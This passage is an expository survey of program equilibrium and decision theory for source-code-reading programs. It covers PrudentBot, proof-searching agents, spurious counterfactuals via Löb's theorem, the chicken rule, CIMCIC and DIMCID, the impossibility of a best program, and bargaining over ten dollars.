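| **CooperateBot** | D, C | D, C |
| **DefectBot** | D, D | D, D |
| **DupocBot** | D, D | C, C |
| **PrudentBot** | D, D | C, C |
| **CupodBot** | D, C | D, D |

The outcomes against CooperateBot and DefectBot are certain because each makes one of PrudentBot's two checks false. Duclaux and colleagues work out what PrudentBot does against 14 programs, including itself, and six of the outcomes depend on proofs of unknown length. If those proofs are too long, the limited PrudentBot defects against its own copy, as did the simplified version that ran both checks in Peano Arithmetic.

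The unlimited PrudentBot avoided this fault by running its second check in PA+1, which has the consistency of PA as an axiom. A limited PrudentBot could try the same thing. Pudlák points out that if one theory proves another consistent, it can prove each Con(n) for the other theory in about log n symbols. PA+1 would therefore need very few symbols to show that DupocBot's search fails, which should allow PrudentBot and DupocBot to cooperate for large k. Duclaux and colleagues don't have this option because their PrudentBot runs both searches in the same system.

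Using PA+1 could create a problem for opponents that reason in PA, since they may need to prove that a search in PA+1 fails. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) describes a conjecture of Pudlák's that implies PA has no proofs of length polynomial in n for statements like "PA+1 has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols". Conjectures of this kind are very hard to prove because, according to Pudlák, a proof would also show that P ≠ NP, which would solve a famous open problem in computer science.

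### The computer-checked version

Arguments about proofs of limited length are easy to get wrong, because a few extra symbols can invalidate them. Duclaux and colleagues therefore wrote their definitions and theorems in Lean. Their library measures the length of every proof, unlike Berns's library of modal agents, and they believe it is the first to do so for programs that read each other's code.

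The library has about 159,000 lines and took two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and theorem statements, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. About 96,000 of the lines prove the polynomial bound on the computation needed to check a proof. The library adds no axioms to Lean's standard ones. To trust the results, a reader has to check that ten definitions mean what they should, and rely on Lean and an existing library of mathematical logic for the rest.

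The Lean code proves what the programs' searches would find, because running the searches would take far too long. It does this for a set of twelve programs, which includes two that look for proofs of statements like "if I cooperate, you cooperate" but doesn't include PrudentBot. These programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against itself, and the library determines the outcome of 69. For each of the other nine, it proves what the programs do if the required proofs fit within the limit and what they do if the proofs don't fit.

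## How can a program work out what its own decision will bring about?

A program can try to prove, for each move it could output, what payoff would follow, and then output the move with the highest payoff. The programs described so far follow fixed rules, such as "cooperate if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates". The new program needs no rule about opponents, only its own code, the opponent's code and the payoffs. Call it Chooser:

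```
Chooser(opponent):
    for each move m:
        look for proofs of "if Chooser(opponent) == m, then my payoff is u"
    return the move with the highest u found
```

The search covers all proofs up to some large length limit.

Suppose Chooser plays an exact copy of itself. The two programs must make the same move, so Chooser can prove that C gives it 2 and D gives it 0. Both proofs are short, and neither requires working out which move Chooser will output. Chooser finds both proofs and outputs C, and so does its copy.

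| Opponent | Payoff proved for C | Payoff proved for D | Chooser's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact copy** | 2 | 0 | C |
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 | D |
| **DefectBot** | −1 | 0 | D |
| **CliqueBot** | −1 | 0 | D |

Like PrudentBot, Chooser cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot, but nobody had to write a test involving DefectBot into its code.

### Where the idea comes from

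Chooser is a two-player version of a program from Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). In the original, the program agent() outputs an action, and the program world() runs agent() and returns a payoff. The agent() program can read both programs. It searches for proofs of statements like "if agent() outputs 1, then world() returns 1,000,000", and outputs the action with the highest payoff.

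Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the player would also take a second box containing $1,000. Slepnev's world() runs agent() twice, once to make the prediction and once to make the choice. It is easy to prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000, so agent() takes one box.

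Slepnev credits the underlying ideas to Vladimir Nesov, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) examines what follows if a program S returns one output instead of another. Any program that runs S as a subroutine receives that output, which affects the rest of its run. Dai calls these effects computational consequences. S's output can also have logical consequences. Suppose another program never runs S but runs a differently written subroutine that always gives the same output. We can then infer what that subroutine returns from the output of S. So Chooser can cooperate with a rewritten copy of itself, as long as it can prove that the two programs make the same move, whereas CliqueBot would defect against a copy with even one extra space in its source code.

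### In what sense does the payoff depend on the decision?

Neither copy's run affects the other's. Once both texts are fixed, the payoff is too, because the whole game is a computation with one possible result. Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) points out that this is an odd control problem. Ordinarily, the outcome is a function of a variable that the controller can set, but here the program "controls" another program that takes no inputs.

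The dependence is logical. From "Chooser outputs C" and the two texts, we can deduce "the payoff is 2". Chooser uses such deductions to select its output, so the payoff is 2 partly because Chooser could prove that C leads to 2 and D to 0. A causal decision theorist can still reply that this kind of dependence shouldn't count.

Chooser also has to reason about a move that it will not make. For a deterministic program, making that move is logically impossible, not just unlikely. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* calls statements about the consequences of something logically impossible "counterpossibles". Chooser handles them with ordinary "if … then" statements, which causes trouble because in logic "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false.

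Slepnev's program avoids this trouble indirectly. If Chooser could prove that it doesn't output D, it could also prove "if I output D, my payoff is a million", because the "if" part would be false. A million would be the highest payoff found, so Chooser would output D, contradicting the first proof. A sound system therefore has no such proof, or at least none short enough to leave room for the extra lines needed to prove the statement about the million.

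### One dollar or ten

That protection depends on a detail of the search. Chooser keeps looking for higher payoffs, but a program might stop at the first payoff it can prove for each move. In *Decision Theories*, orthonormal shows what can then go wrong, using a game with one player who gets $1 for outputting a and $10 for outputting b. The program is supposed to reason like this:

1. If I output a, I get $1.
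2. If I output b, I get $10.
3. So I output b.

But it could also reason like this:

1. I output a.
2. If I output a, I get $1.
3. If I output b, I get $0.
4. So I output a.

Line 3 is true, though it looks false, because the program doesn't output b. The program has proved only true statements and still ends up with $1 instead of $10. In orthonormal's terms, a statement like line 3 is a spurious counterfactual. A program that writes its proofs in a sound system can prove such a statement only about an action it doesn't take.

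This could also happen in the game against a copy if Chooser used a careless search instead of its cautious one. If the program proves that it outputs D, it can prove "if I output C, my payoff is −1". It then picks D, which gives 0, and both copies defect.

A reader of *Decision Theory* (2018), by abramdemski and Scott Garrabrant, objected that a human who reasons about their own actions takes the larger sum without difficulty. Abram Demski replied that someone who knows they will take $10 may also have absurd beliefs about what would happen if they took $5, for example that they would have to be blind. These beliefs do no harm, because the person takes the $10 anyway. A program that is sure it will take the $5 can have equally absurd beliefs about taking the $10, and those beliefs keep it from taking the larger sum.

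Checking a program's predictions afterwards doesn't reveal the mistake. In the comments on *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, one reader imagines a program that relies on estimated probabilities instead of proofs. Action 1 would yield 1,000 and action 2 would yield 5. The program assigns 99% probability to "if I do 1, I get 1" and to "if I do 2, I get 5", so it does 2. Both statements turn out to be true, the first only because the program didn't do 1.

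### How the bad proof gets started

The bad chain of reasoning begins with "I output a". This line seems to assume the conclusion, but one can prove it using Löb's theorem. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) gives the proof step by step for a program that can tell, for any statement, whether PA proves it. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, the later name for Dai's approach.

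For each action, the program tests possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. Suppose it tests $1 first for a and $0 first for b. Let P be the statement "the program outputs a".

1. The rules of the game imply "if a, then $1", so the program records $1 for a.
2. Suppose P has a proof. The program has only one output, so "the program doesn't output b" has a proof too.
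3. Therefore "if b, then $0" has a proof.
4. The program tests $0 first for b, so it records $0.
5. It compares $1 with $0 and outputs a, so P is true.
6. Steps 2 to 5 use only the program's code and the rules of the game, so PA proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

So the program outputs a. Two FairBots cooperate for the same reason, since a proof that they cooperate would lead them to cooperate. The argument doesn't work for b. A proof that the program outputs b would not lower the score for a, because the program tests $1 first when it scores a and stops there.

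Benson-Tilsen works out which action the program takes for every search order. In this game, some of the results are:

| First payoff tested for a | First payoff tested for b | Output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1** | $0 | a | $1 |
| **$10** | $0 | a | $1 |
| **$1** | $10 | b | $10 |
| **$10** | $10 | b | $10 |

The order in the third row works only by luck. If a paid $10 and b paid $5, the same order would make the program choose b.

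### A search that looks for the wrong proof

The program's own search order isn't the only possible cause. Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, separates the program that makes the decision from the one that finds the proofs. The deciding program receives a proof, checks that it is valid, and acts on it if it shows that some action is best. In the $1-or-$10 game, the proof-finder looks for a proof of just one statement:

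X: if the program outputs a, it gets $1, and if it doesn't, it gets at most $1.

If X has a proof, the proof-finder finds it and the program outputs a. The first half of X is then true by the rules of the game, and the second half is true because its "if" part is false. So PA proves that if X has a proof, X is true. By Löb's theorem, X has a proof, and the program takes the $1.

The proof-finder passes on only valid proofs, but it skips the ordinary proof that b is better and keeps searching for the one it was built to find. In the comments, Nesov compares this to motivated skepticism and notes that such a proof-finder "can argue you into doing anything at all".

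An opponent could supply the proof-finder. Suppose a player submits a version of DefectBot with an extra routine in its code, and the other player's program checks any proof that this routine produces. The routine looks for a proof of the following:

Y: if the program outputs C, it gets −1, and if it outputs D, it gets at most −1.

If Y has a proof, the program reads it and outputs C. DefectBot defects, so the program gets −1 and the first half of Y is true. The second half is true because the program doesn't output D. So Y is true if it has a proof, and by Löb's theorem it does have one. The program therefore cooperates with DefectBot, although it would have got 0 by defecting.

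orthonormal suspected that something like this was possible before Slepnev proved it. Nesov had doubted it, because when an opponent makes the ordinary proofs longer, the spurious ones seem to get longer too. The construction gets around this by having the program check a particular proof out of order.

A program can block this attack by proving statements about the opponent's move instead of the payoff, and then looking up the payoff in the table. Defecting scores at least 0 in the table, whatever the opponent does, so no spurious proof can make it look worse than the −1 for cooperating with a defector. orthonormal found no way to exploit such a program in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the program needs to be given a reliable payoff table, because working out the table from the game's code brings back the original problem. It can also still defect against its copy if it finds a spurious proof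 that the copy would defect in response to cooperation.

### Banning the bad line, or looking for short proofs

According to *Decision Theories*, a programmer can't block the bad chain by forbidding the program to use its first line, "I output a", because the program can prove the same thing as a statement about numbers that happens to encode its own code. No program can recognise every such encoding of itself.

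The disguise can be simple. In the comments on their post, Garrabrant describes two copies of a program that each choose between $5 and $10 and both get nothing if their choices differ. A program that ignores proofs about its own choice can still use proofs about its twin's. If it proves that the twin takes $5, it takes $5 too, because taking $10 would leave it with nothing. The twin reasons the same way, so a proof that both take $5 would lead both to take $5, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

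Checking proofs in order of length seems more promising, though Slepnev points out that it can fail by accident. An ordinary proof that b pays $10 only has to work through the rules of the game, while a spurious one has to work through the program's own reasoning, so the ordinary one should usually be shorter and come first. But if the game runs a long, complicated calculation before it pays out the $10, the ordinary proof has to work through that too. The spurious proof can skip the calculation, because it only needs to show that the program never outputs b, so it may be much shorter.

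If the long calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead of $10, the same spurious proof would lead the program to the right action, so a programmer who tested it on that game would see nothing wrong.

A game can also be designed to defeat a search by length. A commenter called gRR described one in reply to Slepnev's post. The game looks for a proof, up to some enormous length, that the program outputs a. If it finds one, it pays $5 for a and nothing for b. Otherwise it pays nothing for a and $10 for b. gRR lets the game search in PA+1, which assumes that PA is consistent, while the program searches in PA. The argument is as follows:

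1. Suppose the game finds a proof that the program outputs a.
2. Then a pays $5 and b pays nothing. PA can confirm this by checking the proof that the game found, so the program can prove that a is best.
3. PA is consistent, so the program finds no proof that b is best.
4. The program therefore outputs a.
5. PA+1 can carry out steps 1 to 4, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the program outputs a.

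The program gets $5. Unlike in the earlier examples, it compares the two actions correctly, since b would pay nothing once the game has found its proof. The program loses the $10 because the game could predict its choice.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Nesov proposed a different repair, which Benson-Tilsen describes. Before the program looks at any payoffs, it checks whether it can prove that it won't take some action. If it can, it takes that action at once:

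```
for each action m:
    if there is a proof that "I don't output m": return m
then compare the payoffs as before
```

People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule. If the proof system is sound, the program never finds such a proof, because the program would immediately make the proved statement false. Without a proof that it doesn't output b, it can't use that statement to derive "if b, then $0". In the $1-or-$10 game, it proves that a yields $1 and b yields $10, so it outputs b.

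Benson-Tilsen proves that, in his model, the only search order that guarantees the best available payoff in every game is the one that tests the highest possible payoff first for every action. This has the same effect as the chicken rule. If the program could prove that it doesn't output b, it would give b the highest possible score, so the proof could not make it choose a lower-scoring action. Slepnev's 2010 program has this protection because it always takes the highest payoff it can find.

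Under this rule, the program can't predict its own output, even though anyone reasoning in a stronger system can. Benson-Tilsen finds this deliberate self-sabotage unsatisfactory, and adds that it is unclear whether a program that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule is also hard to extend to programs that use probabilities. The natural version is to take any action that has probability zero, but this may only raise the action's probability to something infinitely small.

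The chicken rule also depends on a thorough search. Garrabrant notes that an incomplete search might miss "I take $5" but find "I take $5 and 1 + 1 = 2". The rule wouldn't catch the longer statement, which works just as well for deriving spurious counterfactuals.

Even with a perfect search, the program can misjudge an action because of the rule itself. Suppose b always pays 2, while a pays 3 unless PA proves that the program doesn't output a, in which case a pays 0. PA proves no such thing, so a would really pay 3. We can find the program's choice with the method used for modal agents, which starts at level 0 with every statement counted as provable:

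| Level | "Not a" has a proof | "Not b" has a proof | Output | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | a | 0 |
| **1** | false | true | b | 2 |
| **2** | false | false | b | 2 |
| **3** | false | false | b | 2 |

The chicken rule determines the output at levels 0 and 1, and the program compares payoffs from level 2 on. It outputs a only at level 0, where the chicken rule forces it to and the payoff is 0. It therefore proves "if a, then 0", chooses b, and misses the payoff of 3.

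### Exploring at random

If a program takes every action with some small probability, it can't prove that it won't take b. Since a and b are both possible, it can compare what happens on average when it takes each one.

This requires the program to act randomly, not just to be unsure of what it will do. Garrabrant points out that uncertainty would be unjustified if the program never took the action. But a program that explores will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. It could explore extremely rarely and learn from simulations of cases in which its random numbers came out differently. That works only if nothing else in its environment responds to those simulated cases.

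Exploring an action can also have different results from choosing it. For example, a program might take both boxes in Newcomb's problem 99% of the time and only the closed box the other 1%, at random. A predictor that can't foresee the random numbers will expect the program to take both boxes, so it will leave the closed box empty. Whenever the program explores, it finds nothing, and it concludes that taking one box pays $0, even though a program that always took one box would get $1,000,000.

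Copies have the same problem. Suppose two copies usually defect, but each independently explores by cooperating 1% of the time. Their choices are uncorrelated, so defecting looks better by 1 on average, just as it did for a program that assigned a fixed probability to its copy's cooperation. Independent exploration therefore gives the same answer as causal decision theory.

The copies could share their random numbers so that they always explore together. Cooperating would then yield 2 and defecting 0. But Slepnev objects that this amounts to telling the program where its copies are, which it was supposed to work out for itself.

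### Supposing that the code were different

A program whose text leads to a can't output b. So to work out what b would bring about, perhaps it should ask what would happen if it had a different text that led to b. On this view, a program's code depends on its policy, meaning what it would do in every situation. A proof that the actual text outputs a then doesn't apply to the case where the program outputs b, since its text would be different in that case. No conditional about the program's output has an "if" part that is automatically false, so the program doesn't need the chicken rule.

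The difficulty is choosing the other text. The simplest choice is a program that always makes the move in question. In the $1-or-$10 game this works well, because "always a" gets $1 and "always b" gets $10. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program compares what it would get if its text were CooperateBot's with what it would get if its text were DefectBot's:

| Opponent | Payoff with CooperateBot's text | Payoff with DefectBot's text | Move |
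|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 | D |
| **DefectBot** | −1 | 0 | D |
| **Exact copy** | −1 | 0 | D |

The third row follows from the first two. The copy defects against both CooperateBot and DefectBot, so the program expects −1 if it substitutes CooperateBot for its own text and 0 if it substitutes DefectBot. It and its copy therefore both defect, and each gets 0. If the program replaced its own text and its copy's at the same time, it would compare 2 with 0 and cooperate, but it would again need a way to recognise its copies, including rewritten ones.

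Another option is to use whatever text would most plausibly have led to the move, but that text may describe a different game from the one the program is playing. Suppose the program has played the $1-or-$10 game a hundred times and taken the $10 each time. A program that takes action a, the $1 move, after such a record is strange, and the most plausible explanation may involve a strange game as well, perhaps one in which a pays $100. The program might then choose a for a payoff that its actual game doesn't offer.

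### CIMCIC and DIMCID

Two programs that Critch and colleagues defined in 2022 show how much depends on which action a spurious proof triggers. CIMCIC stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", and DIMCID for "defect if my cooperation implies defection". Both search for proofs of at most k symbols:

```
CIMCIC(opponent):
    if there is a proof that "if CIMCIC(opponent) == C, then opponent(CIMCIC) == C": return C
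    else: return D

DIMCID(opponent):
    if there is a proof that "if DIMCID(opponent) == C, then opponent(DIMCID) == D": return D
    else: return C
```

CIMCIC easily cooperates with its own copy, because the statement it has to prove, "if CIMCIC cooperates with its copy, then CIMCIC cooperates with its copy", is true by logic alone. DupocBot needs Löb's theorem and a much longer proof to reach the same result. CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot if k is large enough, because it never checks what would happen if it defected.

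Duclaux and colleagues prove that CIMCIC is unexploitable. As with FairBot, this follows from soundness. If CIMCIC cooperates, it has proved "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Because the proof system is sound, that statement is true, so its opponent cooperates too.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for any opponent, DIMCID defects once k is large enough. This shows that one of the examples given by Critch and colleagues is wrong. In that example DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, which seems plausible because CooperateBot never defects.

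Let p be "DIMCID defects against this opponent" and let q be "the opponent defects against DIMCID". DIMCID looks for a proof of "if not p, then q", which is logically the same as "p or q".

1. Suppose p has a proof.
2. Then "p or q" has a proof, since it follows from p.
3. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so p is true.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves that if p has a proof, then p.
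5. By the version of Löb's theorem for limited proofs, p has a short enough proof when k is large.

The argument never uses q, so the opponent's code makes no difference. DIMCID proves "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects", which is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. This is the same error as proving "if I output b, I get $0" in the $1-or-$10 game.

DIMCID gets 3 against CooperateBot, so the spurious proof happens to help there. Against a copy of itself it gets 0, whereas mutual cooperation would have given it 2. It also gets 0 against DupocBot, which can't find a proof that DIMCID cooperates because DIMCID doesn't. That result settles another question that Critch and colleagues had left open.

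CIMCIC's condition can also be true for the wrong reason. If CIMCIC could prove that it defects against DefectBot, it could prove "if I cooperate, DefectBot cooperates". But that proof would make it cooperate, and the statement would then be false. The level method shows the difference for versions with no limit on proof length:

| Level | CIMCIC's condition has a proof | CIMCIC against DefectBot | DIMCID's condition has a proof | DIMCID against CooperateBot |
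|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | C | true | D |
| **1** | false | D | true | D |
| **2** | false | D | true | D |

At level 0 both programs act as if they had proved their conditions. CIMCIC cooperates while DefectBot defects, which makes CIMCIC's condition false, so from level 1 on it has no proof and defects. DIMCID defects, which makes its condition true, so it defects at every later level too. CIMCIC in effect has a chicken rule for defection, since any proof that it defects would make it cooperate, but DIMCID has no such rule and would defect if it found a proof that it defects.

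## Is there a best program to submit?

No program does best against every opponent, whereas in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma defecting is always the better move. Take any program X, and suppose the other player submits this:

```
Spite(opponent):
    if opponent == the source code of X: return D
    else: return C
```

No program is the best reply to every opponent. For any program X, there is a program, Spite, that defects against X's exact source code and cooperates with every other program. X earns at most 0 against Spite, while any other program, even X with one extra space, earns 2 by cooperating or 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues use this argument, which also applies to DefectBot, the program that always defects. DefectBot earns 0 against the Spite written for it, while a copy with an extra space earns 3.

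Duclaux and colleagues include such a program, DupocTrollBot, in their library. It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is DupocBot's, and otherwise cooperates. When the limit on proof length is large enough, DupocBot earns 0 against it and CooperateBot earns 2.

### Opponents that respond only to behaviour

One objection is that Spite shouldn't count, because it punishes X for its text rather than for anything X does. In his interview with Oesterheld, Filan imagines someone who punches anyone using a particular decision theory and gives everyone else a million dollars, which wouldn't show that the theory gives bad advice. Oesterheld answers that most people would want the payoff to depend on behaviour, but he doubts that this condition is enough.

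Modal agents show why it isn't. An extra space makes no difference to them, but Barasz and colleagues describe one, TrollBot, that cooperates exactly when Peano Arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot:

| Program | Payoff against DefectBot | Payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | −1 | 2 |
| **FairBot** | 0 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 0 | 0 |

The same trick works against any modal agent X. Let Y be another modal agent that makes a different move from X against some modal agent W. Someone can then write a program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent makes the same move against W as Y does, and otherwise defects. The program may need a stronger system than PA to find the proof, but some system PA+n is always enough. It defects against X, which earns at most 0, and cooperates with Y, which earns at least 2.

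We could tighten the condition and count only opponents that respond to how a program treats them, not to how it treats others. This excludes TrollBot, though it also excludes PrudentBot, which checks what its opponent does against DefectBot. There is still no best modal agent, because of a family of programs that Barasz and colleagues call WaitFairBot. WaitFairBot(K) cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. In the level-by-level calculation for modal agents, it defects against everyone from level 0 to level K. After that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower level from K up. With K = 1, the moves are:

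| Level | WaitFairBot against CooperateBot | WaitFairBot against FairBot | FairBot against WaitFairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | D | D | C |
| **1** | D | D | D |
| **2** | C | D | D |
| **3** | C | D | D |

CooperateBot gets 2 and FairBot gets 0. A more patient version of FairBot, which accepts proofs in a stronger system, would cooperate with this WaitFairBot but fail against one with a larger K. The argument goes like this:

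1. Suppose a modal agent defects against DefectBot from level n on, and K is at least n.
2. At every level below K, WaitFairBot(K) makes the same moves as DefectBot.
3. A modal agent's move at level K depends only on lower levels, so the agent defects against WaitFairBot(K) at level K.
4. WaitFairBot(K) needed cooperation at that level, so it never cooperates.

A modal agent that defects against DefectBot therefore earns at most 0 against some WaitFairBot, where CooperateBot would earn 2. A modal agent that cooperates with DefectBot earns −1, when it could have earned 0 by defecting. So no modal agent does best against all of these opponents, even though each opponent responds only to how the agent acts toward it.

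In an online discussion of the paper by Barasz and colleagues, one participant suggested cooperating by default with programs that are too long to analyse. Someone replied that this would reward people for writing defecting programs that nobody can analyse. Defecting is safer against an opponent whose move you can't predict, though it loses the cooperation of a WaitFairBot.

A program can also lose points by ignoring its opponent's text. JustBot, another example from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two make the same move against any opponent. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text earns 3 by defecting against JustBot. Modal agents can't do this because they can't treat FairBot and JustBot differently.

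Barasz and colleagues still think PrudentBot is good enough against the modal agents we might expect to meet, because they see no reason to expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally. They haven't found a way to make that expectation precise, but it changes the problem from finding a program that is best against everyone to finding one that does well against likely opponents.

### Should a program defect against CooperateBot?

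Defecting against CooperateBot earns 3, while cooperating earns 2. Barasz and colleagues point out that any natural phenomenon that doesn't predict your actions behaves like CooperateBot or DefectBot, and that you wouldn't want to make concessions to rocks for not falling on you. They make an exception for things whose welfare you care about, because you may then prefer mutual cooperation for its own sake, and the game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma.

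The extra 1 can cost more than it's worth if other programs reward leniency. Suppose some players submit a program, call it Patron, that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test and PrudentBot fails it:

| Opponent | FairBot's payoff | PrudentBot's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 3 |
| **Patron** | 2 | 0 |

If these are the only opponents, PrudentBot is the better choice when CooperateBot is more than twice as likely as Patron. Like Patron, Oesterheld's mixture of countdown programs tests how opponents treat CooperateBot, and a player could submit that mixture to get stable cooperation. A player could therefore have a reason to use such a test, although Patron itself may seem as contrived as TrollBot, and a program that cooperates with CooperateBot but defects against Patron can exploit Patron.

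A CooperateBot from a careless programmer and one from Oesterheld's mixture can have exactly the same text, so a program can't tell them apart by reading the code more carefully. They differ in what else the player might have submitted, which the program can't read. Filan considers a program that first judges whether someone designed its opponent strategically. He worries that two programmers might write this check differently and that one of them might get it wrong. The extra code would also make it harder for others to prove things about the program.

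Filan and Oesterheld discuss how a proof-searching program could test whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. One version, call it Opportunist, adds such a test to CIMCIC, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's:

```
Opportunist(opponent):
    if PA proves "if I defect, my opponent cooperates": return D
    if PA proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates": return C
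    return D
```

Opportunist defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, and it cooperates with its copy. Because the two copies make the same move, "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" is equivalent to "I cooperate". A proof of this would make Opportunist defect, so a sound system has no such proof. The statement in the second line, "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", is true by logic alone, so both copies cooperate. If the second line used FairBot's test instead, both tests would require the same proof, and the copies would defect because the test that leads to defection comes first.

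Oesterheld suspected a further problem, which is that other programs may be unable to prove that Opportunist's first search fails. This is what happens with FairBot:

| Level | "If I defect, it cooperates" has a proof | "If I cooperate, it cooperates" has a proof | Opportunist | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | true | true | D | C |
| **1** | true | true | D | D |
| **2** | false | true | C | D |
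| **3** | false | false | D | D |
| **4** | false | false | D | D |

Both programs get 0. Opportunist scores 1 more than FairBot does against CooperateBot, but 2 less against FairBot. PrudentBot's cruder test avoids the loss against FairBot.

For a tournament, Oesterheld suggests simpler additions, such as defecting against any opponent that never reads its input. He thinks a player who wants to win should consider many such tricks, but he doesn't find them satisfying as a theory.

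### Do programs built on different ideas cooperate?

Two players who both want mutual cooperation may still write very different programs. Grounded FairBot usually simulates its opponent, while FairBot looks for proofs. Oesterheld shows in his 2022 note that the two programs cooperate with each other. Let P be the statement "grounded FairBot cooperates with FairBot, whatever its random numbers are".

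1. If P has a proof, FairBot finds it and cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does grounded FairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot's move.
3. Both facts follow from the programs' code, so PA proves that if P has a proof, then P.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
5. FairBot therefore finds a proof of P and cooperates, and grounded FairBot does too.

Step 2 is the main step. Grounded FairBot doesn't search for proofs, but it copies FairBot's move, so playing against it is like playing against a copy. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem here, because "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" follows directly from grounded FairBot's code.

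A proof in PA can handle the coin toss by treating the random bits as an extra input. Suppose grounded FairBot cooperates outright when its first three bits are all 0, which happens with probability 1/8. The proof then needs only two cases, one where those bits are all 0 and one where they aren't. Grounded FairBot cooperates in both cases if FairBot does.

PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with grounded FairBot. The original PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that defect against DefectBot, and grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot with some small probability e, so PrudentBot defects against it. If e is 0.1, PrudentBot's player gets 0.3 on average and grounded FairBot's player gets −0.1. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − e, which is 0.9 here, the two programs cooperate and each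 player gets 2.

With this change, and with e at most 2/3, any two of FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and grounded FairBot cooperate and form a program equilibrium. The players don't have to agree in advance on which of the four to use. These results assume unlimited proof searches.

Two CliqueBots with different wording defect against each other, even though they use the same idea. Filan points out that they also behave differently, since each cooperates with a program that the other defects against.

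People call the four compatible programs robust, but the word has no agreed formal definition. Program equilibrium doesn't capture robustness, because two identical CliqueBots form an equilibrium just as two FairBots do.

### Dividing ten dollars

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious goal for two players in the same position, but many games have no such goal. Suppose two programs each name a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to at most 10, each player gets the number of dollars their program named. Otherwise both get nothing.

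Suppose a program called Maximizer always chooses the number that gives it the highest payoff. Against its copy it names 5, because both will name the same number and 5 is the highest that works. Against a program that always names some number n, it names 10 − n, the most it can get. But a player who expects to face Maximizer should submit "always 9", because Maximizer then names 1 and the player gets $9 instead of $5. So two Maximizers are not a program equilibrium.

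"Always 5" doesn't have this weakness, since no opponent can get more than $5 from it. But it gets nothing against "always 9", while Maximizer gets $1. Whether it should have taken the dollar depends on why the other player submitted "always 9". If they expected your program to give in, a program that refuses takes away their reason for submitting it. If they would have submitted it anyway, refusing only loses you the dollar. As with CooperateBot, the opponent's source code may be the same in both cases.

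Oesterheld suggests a middle course of cooperating somewhat with a greedy opponent while punishing it enough to make the greed unprofitable. For example, a program could respond to "always 9" by naming 1 half the time and 5 the other half. The greedy player then averages $4.50, less than the $5 they would have got by naming 5, and the player who submitted the program averages $0.50 instead of nothing.

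This assumes that 5 is the right share, but nothing about reading source code implies that. If player 1 submits "always 7" and player 2 submits "always 3", neither can gain by changing programs. All eleven ways to divide the $10 were already equilibria of the ordinary game, and letting the programs read each other's code doesn't remove any of them.

Searching for proofs doesn't select one either. Let Demand(a) be a program that names a if PA proves that its opponent names at most 10 − a, and otherwise names 10. By Löb's theorem, Demand(6) and Demand(4) name 6 and 4 when they meet, and two copies of Demand(5) name 5 each. But when Demand(6) meets Demand(5), neither can find the proof it needs, so both name 10 and get nothing. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural analogues of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining game, but do not show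 how to resolve it.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this problem miscoordination. Each player uses a strategy from some efficient equilibrium, but the strategies are incompatible. The paper examines whether programs could reduce the resulting losses by renegotiating, and when players who maximize their expected payoff would want their programs to do so.

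A gentler fallback can encourage players to demand more. Suppose you think your opponent will name either 4 or 5. Naming 5 gets you $5 for certain. Naming 6 gets you $6 if the opponent names 4 and nothing otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of a 4 is above 5/6. If the programs instead renegotiate after a clash so that each player gets $3, the threshold falls to 2/3.

One might hope to program both sides with a principle of fairness. In the game above, symmetry points to 5 each. But suppose player 2 has to pay three quarters of any winnings in tax. Here are three principles one might use:

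| Principle | Player 1 names | Player 2 names | Payoffs after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal payoffs** | 2 | 8 | 2 and 2 |
| **Highest product of payoffs, as John Nash proposed** | 5 | 5 | 5 and 1.25 |
| **Highest total payoff** | 10 | 0 | 10 and 0 |

If player 1's program follows Nash's principle and player 2's aims for equal payoffs, the programs name 5 and 8 and both players get nothing. Comparing code or proving things about it can enforce any of these divisions once the players have agreed on one, but they need some other way to agree.

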